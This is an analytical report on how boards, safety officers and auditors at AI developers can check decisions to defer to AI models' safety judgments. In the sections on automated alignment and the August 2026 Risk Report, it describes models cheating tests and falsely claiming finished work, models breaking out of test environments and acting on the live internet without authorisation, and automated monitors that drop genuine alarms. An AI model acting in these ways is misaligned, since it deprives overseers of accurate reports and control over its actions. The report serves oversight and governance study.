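# Internal checks on an AI developer's decision to rely on AI safety judgment

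## What it means to rely on an AI's safety judgment, and what a check must be able to do

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to judge whether each new large AI model they build is safe enough to train, use internally and release. Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind that judgment. Models now do a growing share of it, including writing tests, running experiments and reading records of other models' behaviour for signs of trouble. If that share keeps growing, managers will eventually have to choose whether to accept a model's conclusion about safety when nobody on the staff has worked out the answer independently. An internal check is a person or body within the company's structure that can question, delay or stop that choice. Candidates include the executive responsible for safety, advisory committees, the board of directors, an independent trust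 with a say over the board, and the employees.

The companies expect to face this choice because they doubt that people can keep up. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, is a small field. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, arguing that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, who co-led that team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes for a model that researchers would trust more than themselves to do alignment research, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*.

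### Degrees of deference

Deferring to an AI, or handing off to it, means here that its conclusions about safety settle a question without humans independently re-deriving them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses the word more broadly, for AIs doing virtually all the work of building better successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It places this at one end of a spectrum. At the other end, developers treat a model as a schemer, a system that secretly works against them, and rely only on safeguards that would hold even then. In between, a developer can defer on some tasks and keep people in charge of others, which Redwood expects to matter well before anyone hands over everything.

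A company's reliance on AI in its safety decisions can be divided into four degrees. In the first, the AI drafts the evidence by writing the test code, running the experiment and plotting the result, and people decide what the result means. In the second, the AI reviews evidence, its own or another model's, and points people to what deserves attention. In the third, its verdict alone decides whether a safety check is passed. In the fourth, the AI runs the next round of alignment work, choosing the questions as well as answering them.

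An AI brought in to review cases can quickly end up deciding them. Anthropic has a system that reads records of what its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) have done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach humans. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Unless staff also sample the others, the automated review decides them.

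An AI can have expert-level ability without anyone having to defer to it, as the Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He uses the term "hand-off" only for the stage at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in the safety or quality of the research. Before that stage, an AI could match the best human experts while people still evaluate its output, or even let the research run ahead and step in only when they see a problem. Carlsmith is hopeful about this approach for work that people can test by experiment or formal proof, but much less so for conceptual work, where the only available test is people thinking hard about it. He also grants that a company will weigh the safety that human evaluators add against the speed it loses by keeping them.

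### Three ways to hand over

A developer that intends to hand over responsibility can do so in three ways. In a one-time handoff, it entrusts a single AI system with the whole remaining job of producing safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In an iterated handoff, the system gets the smaller job of building a more capable successor that people can trust and passing the responsibility on to it. The third way is to build an AI advisor and ask it whether it should be trusted with either of those jobs. The advisor may run experiments before it answers. A developer can combine these approaches, for instance by consulting an advisor before each step of an iterated handoff.

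The choice of strategy affects what a board or committee sees. A one-time handoff is a large, visible decision. An iterated handoff comes up again with each generation of models, and each time it looks much like the one the board approved before. With an advisor, the developer has already asked the AI whose judgment is at issue the question that a sceptical director would most want to ask.

Under any of the three, handing over a task makes things safer only if the AI does it better than the people it replaces and deserves more trust than they do. Staff can get a fair idea of its competence by working with it for some months. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a model that hides its aims will behave well while it expects to be watched. Transformer asked alignment researchers what test or checklist they use to decide whether a model is ready for alignment research, and they knew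 of no public benchmark and no agreement on what would be good enough.

Redwood Research calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much rather see developers gain more time, but it thinks a developer that can't do so probably has no better option. It tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with perhaps a month's lead. That estimate mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem. It also assumes a "Basin of Good Deference", a condition in which the first trusted AIs are sound enough to make each later generation more aligned and wiser. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists and much less sure how hard it is to get into. If that is right, most of the risk is in the first handover, where an internal check could do the most good.

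### How far the laboratories say they have gone

The best-known figures for 2026 come from the companies themselves. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no human is involved. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Mint, it concluded that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. (The Business Times, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.) More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or higher,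 and none was at level 5.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform. If that number holds around the clock, that is about 90,000 eight-hour working days every day, more than any staff could read through. The 26 percent covers research of every kind, so it doesn't directly measure how much safety judgment has moved to the model. Safety's share of research computing is a closer measure. In one sample week in July, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent in the research that AI carried out itself, according to The Business Times. Anthropic called these shares conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

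OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August; before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI used an agentic classifier to obtain its success rates, so an AI did some of the grading in the company's report on its own AIs' abilities.

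One outside group, the AI risk nonprofit METR, has examined the evidence behind such numbers, spending eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Humans were still in control of the research, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show competitors how to go faster, as ETV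 Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Days later, Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this determination rests on the models Anthropic expects to build.

### Why there may be no decision to veto

These figures don't show a particular day on which somebody decided to defer. Claude now produces code faster than people can read it, and human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Managers try to relieve constraints like this. Suppose a safety team re-checks every result that a model produces. The results hold up, so the team starts checking only a sample. The sample holds up too, so the team starts checking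 only cases that another model has flagged. A year later, a researcher approves results after reading a weekly summary and could no longer tell a sound result from a faked one. Each change saved some days and seemed reasonable given the one before, and a team lead could make any of them without asking a committee, let alone the board.

Speed makes this worse. If AI shortens the time to the next model, each generation leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps build its successor, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). One remedy is to track how reliance on AI changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effect on human oversight, out of concern that oversight may fall behind. If a company recorded what share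 of its safety conclusions humans had re-derived, its directors could at least ask about any fall in that share.

Another remedy is a deliberate pause. When Anthropic finishes training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model work on its successors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a secondhand account of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The waiting period does not apply to safety work. There is a case for this exemption, since few people want alignment research to wait, but it means the rule would probably not stop a new model from writing its successor's alignment tests on its first day.

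### The test decision

This report applies each internal check to an invented case, called the test decision. A developer wants to train a successor to its best model. The current model writes the successor's alignment tests, runs them on small trial versions and grades the answers. Human researchers then re-check the work by looking for gaps in the tests, grading a share of the answers themselves and writing their own opinion. The full training run waits three weeks for this re-check, which changed nothing important in the last two generations. Managers now propose to drop it, rely on the model's grades and start training three weeks earlier.

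Under the proposal, the AI would go from drafting and reviewing evidence to settling the question itself, although in the company's paperwork this would look like a schedule change. The managers have a real argument, because a check that finds nothing still takes time, and three weeks matter in this industry. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But two rounds in which the re-checkers found nothing are weak evidence about a third, more capable model. Those results could mean that the tests were good or that the re-checkers were missing problems.

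### Who can overrule the managers

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Managers run the business day to day under the board's authority. Directors usually meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know about the business from the managers they oversee, so they will not consider a change to a training schedule unless a rule requires it or someone brings it to them.

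Directors also have legal duties under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. They must inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. Such a board would therefore face little legal risk whether it delayed a training run on safety grounds or listened to the managers and let the run proceed.

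A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives directors a stronger legal basis for choosing a costly delay but doesn't require them to choose one. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

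A nonprofit has no owners who can collect its profits, and its directors must serve its stated mission. It can control an ordinary business by holding the right to appoint and remove that business's directors, even if outside investors own most of the shares. OpenAI has this structure, with a nonprofit foundation above the company. The arrangement is a weaker check if largely the same people serve on both boards, because the upper board will then seldom overrule the lower one.

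### Five conditions for a working check

Formal power of this sort would not be enough to stop the test decision. The people who hold it must also learn of the proposal, understand it and act before the training run begins. The five conditions below are this reference's own test of whether they could do that, and do not come from any statute or company policy.

1. Trigger: a rule or event has to bring the decision to the check, because nobody vetoes a schedule change that never reaches them.
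2. Information: the check needs evidence from some source besides the model and the managers who want to go ahead, or it can only repeat their conclusion.
3. Independence: its members must be able to refuse without losing their jobs or a large part of their wealth, since people with that much at stake tend to find reasons to agree.
4. Authority: a refusal has to bind the managers, who can otherwise thank the check for its advice and start the run.
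5. Time: the answer must come before training starts and while the company still employs people who can do the re-check, because after that there is little left to save.

A check needs all five. METR's work at Anthropic, though external, is a fair example of what some of them achieve without the others. The team had extensive access, eleven weeks and the freedom to reach its own conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind those conclusions, but it had no power to halt anything.

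Authority can also be too narrow. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI considers this pattern consistent with researchers moving some of their work to models outside the restriction. In the test decision, a veto that covered only the one training run would still let managers start a slightly smaller model based on the same unchecked grades.

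## The safety evidence that decision makers see when AI produced much of it

An executive who approves a new model relies on a document that summarises the evidence about its risks. At Anthropic the main one is the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all the company's models, including some it runs only internally. Staff and AI agents run tests, employees add their own judgment of what a model can do, and a few authors draft the argument. Reviewers inside and sometimes outside the company then criticise the draft before Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. AI now does part of the work at several of these stages, and an error at one stage passes to the next unless somebody catches it.

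### When the tests run out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its current safety policy, rated the risk from automated research and development "very low" and the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". The first rating depended on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, being unable to do the work of the company's researchers. Anthropic had autonomy tests for this question, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, meaning that it scored so high that a better model could hardly score higher. A saturated test shows that a model has reached a certain level but not how far past it the model has gone, so Anthropic put the question to its staff.

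METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. Sixteen employees answered. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 percent. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have recorded them all as thinking it unlikely.

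Five respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the employees hard. But following up only on the alarming answers will mostly produce reasons to lower them. The wording also favored lower answers, since the table with the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

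METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. If it had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied instead on information that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of science. The people who approved the rating in February did not have that record of public use, and no such record will exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

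Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap that a reader could have found without any data. The company argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR had few complaints about how openly Anthropic presented the evidence, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the same model, was similarly positive about this. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent.

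METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic first published it and one that anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends the first. METR started work on March 6 and published on May 8. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. The review took nine weeks, three times as long as the delay that managers want to remove in the test decision.

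### Errors that nobody planted

People wrote the survey, answered it and interpreted it, so AI had little to do with its faults. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens as AI agents take over more of this work. The four researchers are at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They leave scheming aside and argue that even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything, automated research could lead a company to conclude that a badly misaligned model is safe.

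One scenario is an iterated handoff, in which people do less of the work with each generation of AI. Each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the successor goes into use.

Much of the argument depends on which research tasks people can supervise. Some tasks are crisp, such as writing code that has to run, and experts agree on whether the result is right. Others are fuzzy because nobody can state the criterion exactly. Anyone can still judge some fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but fuzziness is a problem when human judgment of the result is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887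 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because ideas in physics were easy to test, whereas an alignment team can't safely deploy a possibly dangerous system to check whether the last assessment was right.

Bowkis and colleagues single out two tasks in any safety assessment. The first is to judge how much researchers can learn about a model from a good result on an indirect measure. Researchers rely on indirect measures, such as the model's answers on honesty tests or signals inside its network, because they cannot directly measure how an advanced model would behave with real power. The second task is to combine all the results into one estimate, although the results may share methods and assumptions.

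Human researchers make mistakes at both tasks, but an AI's mistakes will probably be harder to find, for several reasons. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also go wrong in ways people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Agents also produce far more research than people, so reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, agents may offer arguments that no human can follow.

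Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of cases by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent. These are extreme conditions, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Their forecast that errors will become harder to catch rests on reasoning, and nobody has yet measured how often reviewers miss flaws in AI-written alignment research compared with human work.

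Sound results can still add up to a wrong conclusion. The authors imagine ten papers by one model, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all. Giving reviewers only the most important papers doesn't solve this, because the company then has to trust whoever chose them, which may be the same model.

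Human authors already have trouble combining evidence. In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic assessed its Mythos Preview model, including the danger that misalignment might spread through the model's use after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* broadly agreed with that analysis but criticized the later sections, which gave Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk, for not mentioning the danger. An executive who read only the conclusions would not have known that the analysis existed.

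### Twenty analyses

Suppose a committee's evidence for a new model consists of twenty analyses, each with an independent 2 percent chance of containing an unnoticed flaw. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 percent. So there is about a 33 percent chance that at least one is flawed, even though each looks very reliable.

The committee has time to re-check two of the twenty analyses, picks them at random and always recognises a flaw. If exactly one of the twenty is flawed, the committee has a 10 percent chance of picking it and would have to re-check eighteen to raise that to 90 percent. The members therefore learn very little from two clean results. The chance that at least one of the other eighteen is flawed is still about 30 percent.

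One flawed analysis may do limited harm if nineteen sound ones contradict it. That protection weakens if one model wrote all twenty and its errors are correlated. In the extreme case, all twenty depend on the same assumption, so if there is a 2 percent chance that the assumption is wrong, there is at least a 2 percent chance that all twenty are flawed.

| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
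| Chance that at least one analysis is flawed | about 33% | 2% |
| Chance that all twenty are flawed | practically zero | 2% |
| Chance that two random picks include a flawed analysis | 10%, if one is flawed | 100%, if the shared assumption is wrong |

When twenty analyses rely on the same assumption, the chance that at least one is flawed is much lower than if their errors were independent. But if the assumption fails, all twenty are flawed, and no sound analysis is left to contradict the others. Suppose the assumption has a 2 percent chance of failing, and a flawed analysis would clear a dangerous model. The chance that all twenty clear it by mistake is then 2 percent, the same as if the company had done only one analysis. A director who counts twenty reassuring results will think there is much more evidence than there is.

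The committee now always draws a flawed analysis if there is one, but it still has to recognise the flaw. A re-checker who shares the assumption will approve both analyses and would approve the other eighteen too, so re-checking more of them in the same way adds almost nothing. Having one person work out a result from scratch by a different method is more useful. Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns, and a list of analyses doesn't show where. In the test decision, the tests, the trial runs and the grades all come from one model, so the committee should expect the model's errors to be closer to the second column.

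### Replies from the hopeful

Many researchers still think that people can manage these problems, partly because much alignment research produces results that people can test by experiment. Joe Carlsmith also sees the best prospects for automation in this kind of research. Bowkis and colleagues answer that work that seems clear-cut involves many small judgments. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the results.

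Another reply is that each step can be small. If a successor is only slightly more capable than the current model, the current model may be able to do the research the successor needs. Redwood's "Basin of Good Deference" is a more optimistic version, in which sound early AIs make later ones sounder. This would answer the worry about undetected errors if the first trusted AIs were good at the judgments people can't check, but that is hard to know beforehand because people can't check them.

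Bowkis and colleagues also address the hope, which they trace to a 2026 podcast interview with Dario Amodei, that training on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them with checkable answers, will eventually carry over to tasks without them. Models have already learned to write well, for example, though no test defines good writing. They reply that people are good judges of writing and could give the models reliable feedback, which people can't do for the hardest parts of alignment research.

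Researchers are also working on scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. In one method, debate, two AIs argue and a person judges only the point that decides the dispute. Debate suits claims that break down into logical steps, but a safety assessment is a collection of probabilities that depend on one another, and according to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method combines them satisfactorily. They still think breaking a problem into parts is useful, provided that people judge the parts better than the whole, but they consider how often this is true in alignment an open question.

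A simpler reply for the models of 2025 was that they made too many mistakes to hide anything. Anthropic (2025) relied on this in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, arguing that if the model had tried complicated sabotage, it would have failed visibly often enough for staff to notice. The argument was reasonable at the time, but it weakens as models become more reliable, and Anthropic expected that fairly soon models might be able to subvert many of its alignment assessments.

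Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without warning them, to see whether they catch the faults. If they miss simple ones, we should not expect them to find subtle ones. Its author writes that the plan mostly does not work in its present form, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, looks for them.

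A company could run a small version of this during the test decision to learn how much weight to give the re-checkers' two clean rounds. If someone planted ten flaws in the next batch of grades and the re-checkers found two, managers would know the re-check was weak and have reason to improve it before anyone relied on the model's grades alone.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings (the successor to February's sabotage category) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later explained in a system card, the document it publishes with each new model, that the change reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In late July,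 the company had reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment. Days later, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Yet Anthropic kept its main argument, writing that its case "likely still support[s]" the old rating and that it had changed the rating because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Whoever approves such a report sees an argument for one rating and a conclusion that gives another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) adds that he knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" and "medium". Without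 one, it is hard for an executive or a director to say what should happen when the rating changes.

Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

Anthropic also corrected its February report. Its filters against help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, and the setting that turned them off had also turned off logging. The company had not considered these platforms when it wrote the report, and it now rates the risk at that time as "low" rather than the "very low" it published. METR could not have caught this, because it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers who test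 a document's reasoning will often miss what the document omits.

AI models did much of the checking behind the August report. To find out whether anyone had misused the contractor platforms, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of about 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from those exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The conclusion therefore depends on Sonnet 5 not having missed anything important in the millions of exchanges it did not flag. The 30 random transcripts do not test this, because they all came from the exercises.

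Anthropic also uses its models to monitor its models. In its automated review of agents' records, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 do the first reading, and a second automated stage removes likely false alarms before anything reaches people. According to thezvi, this second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Opus 4.8 reviews code changes, and a Mythos model checks whether training environments reward power-seeking.

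Anthropic had also found a partial replacement for its saturated tests. CoBench measures how many of the company's past research problems a model can trace to their cause, excluding those that Mythos Preview already solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8 percent. That score is more useful to an executive than sixteen answers of "unlikely" if the 85 percent threshold is right, but nobody can test the threshold until a model reaches it.

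Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 the draft, along with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it what the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The model finished in 24 minutes. It began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it found the text candid and largely faithful, according to The Next Web. It also made three criticisms. The first was that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a mechanism meant to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the model's alignment and thought the company could have described in general terms.

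These are useful criticisms, and a human reviewer would have needed far longer to read as widely. But they give little reason to think that Mythos 5 would notice errors it shares with the models under review. They also didn't have much effect. Anthropic called them fair, said it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail with more time, and published the report. Mythos 5 also noted that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the rating. A director would learn more from hearing both sides of that dispute than from the one-word rating that resulted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for this one.

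### Internal reviewers and internal audit

Employees can read what a company redacts for outsiders. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which challenges the company's own safety arguments, to review the case that Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published the internal review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside one by METR. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the project as involving six months of analysis and information from hundreds of people.

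Both groups of reviewers saw the redacted passages, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. It then revised the text in response to their comments. Anthropic said the revisions mostly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards. The team also wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 fell short of the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic gave this report to METR but left it out of the published pilot, although it bore on an actual decision about safeguards. The pilot was practice, because Opus 4 had not reached the threshold and no decision under the company's policy depended on the reviewers' conclusions. It therefore doesn't show whether the team could have stopped anything.

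Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed a more formal arrangement in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal audit is a permanent unit, common in large companies, that examines whether risk management and controls work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. In the model that auditors use, the first line of defence is the people who build a product, the second is the risk specialists who advise and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. The Stress-Testing Team is closest to the second line, because it challenges the reasoning of the people who write a safety case. Schuett thinks that internal audit could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate idea of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

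In the test decision, an auditor could ask how many of the current model's grades people had worked out independently, who had chosen the sample, whether anybody had ever planted a flaw to test the re-checkers, and whether the managers had told the board that they wanted to stop the re-check. The auditor could answer these questions in days, without judging whether the successor was aligned, and a director could understand the answers.

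Schuett also notes that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last of these drawbacks may be the hardest to fix for AI-written safety research. An auditor who doesn't understand the research can confirm that the re-check took place but can't tell whether it would have caught a serious error.

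## Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve the company's Risk Reports. The RSO is a staff member who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Their powers come from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

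### From draft to approval

Anthropic's subject experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive it along with criticism from staff and usually from trusted outsiders. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that selects a majority of the directors.

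The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They can still object, and can replace the chief executive if they object strongly enough, but by then they would be reversing a decision. They receive the staff's criticisms along with the conclusion, which helps them see where people inside the company disagreed.

Anthropic makes one exception to this order. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends in major part on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger given the risks that other developers' models already pose. It makes sense not to leave this argument to the executives alone, because any company in a race can make it at any time, and it becomes more persuasive as the other companies become more reckless.

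The exception is narrower than it seems. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry's AI to be high and relies even partly on a marginal argument, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust get a vote only if the argument plays a "major role". Someone has to decide whether its role is major, and the RSO makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. The exception also doesn't apply to a report that finds the absolute risk low, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August, because a company that considers its own models safe has no need to point to anyone else's. Executives therefore have less need to ask the board when they are more confident that their models are safe.

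### The officer's duties and independence

The RSO has six listed duties: proposing updates to the policy, approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, overseeing the policy's implementation and the resources for it, handling reports of possible breaches, and interpreting the policy in doubtful cases.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have served as RSO. Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, was the first, and the company announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed him. The current policy does not name anyone. Both men ran much of the technical work that an RSO has to approve, and like other founders they presumably hold much of their wealth in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according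 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The share price can now react if an RSO delays a model.

A founder serving as RSO has advantages over a hired compliance officer. He understands the research, has known the chief executive for years and would be hard to dismiss quietly. The next RSO may not have these advantages, and the policy gives the officer no fixed term, no separate reporting line to the board and no protection against dismissal by the chief executive. It also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two. Both must approve a Risk Report, so an RSO could presumably block one by refusing to sign, but Anthropic can start a training run without waiting for a Risk Report.

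Anthropic did plan for an RSO who breaks the rules: if a staff complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. It has no matching arrangement for an RSO who is right and whom the chief executive overrules. (In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic wants controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting round a company's rules on internal use of very advanced models. It does not commit to following those recommendations alone.)

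The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether it followed its own procedures. Earlier self-reviews did find faults. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance (Anthropic, 2026). The company deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but doing so did it almost no harm.

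### The automated R&D threshold

The policy lists several capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The one most relevant to deferring to AI is automated research and development, meaning AI that could either replace large, first-rate research teams or dramatically speed up their work in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it expects its models to be strong there and because faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other dangers.

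To meet the substitution criterion, Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would qualify. A model that did not choose the direction of research would fail the criterion, even if it did everything else.

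Acceleration requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress will probably speed up further if the trend continues.

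Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together they give 3 × 3 = 9 times the "effective scaling", equivalent to nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times. Because the gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress means 81 times in one year, not 18. If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

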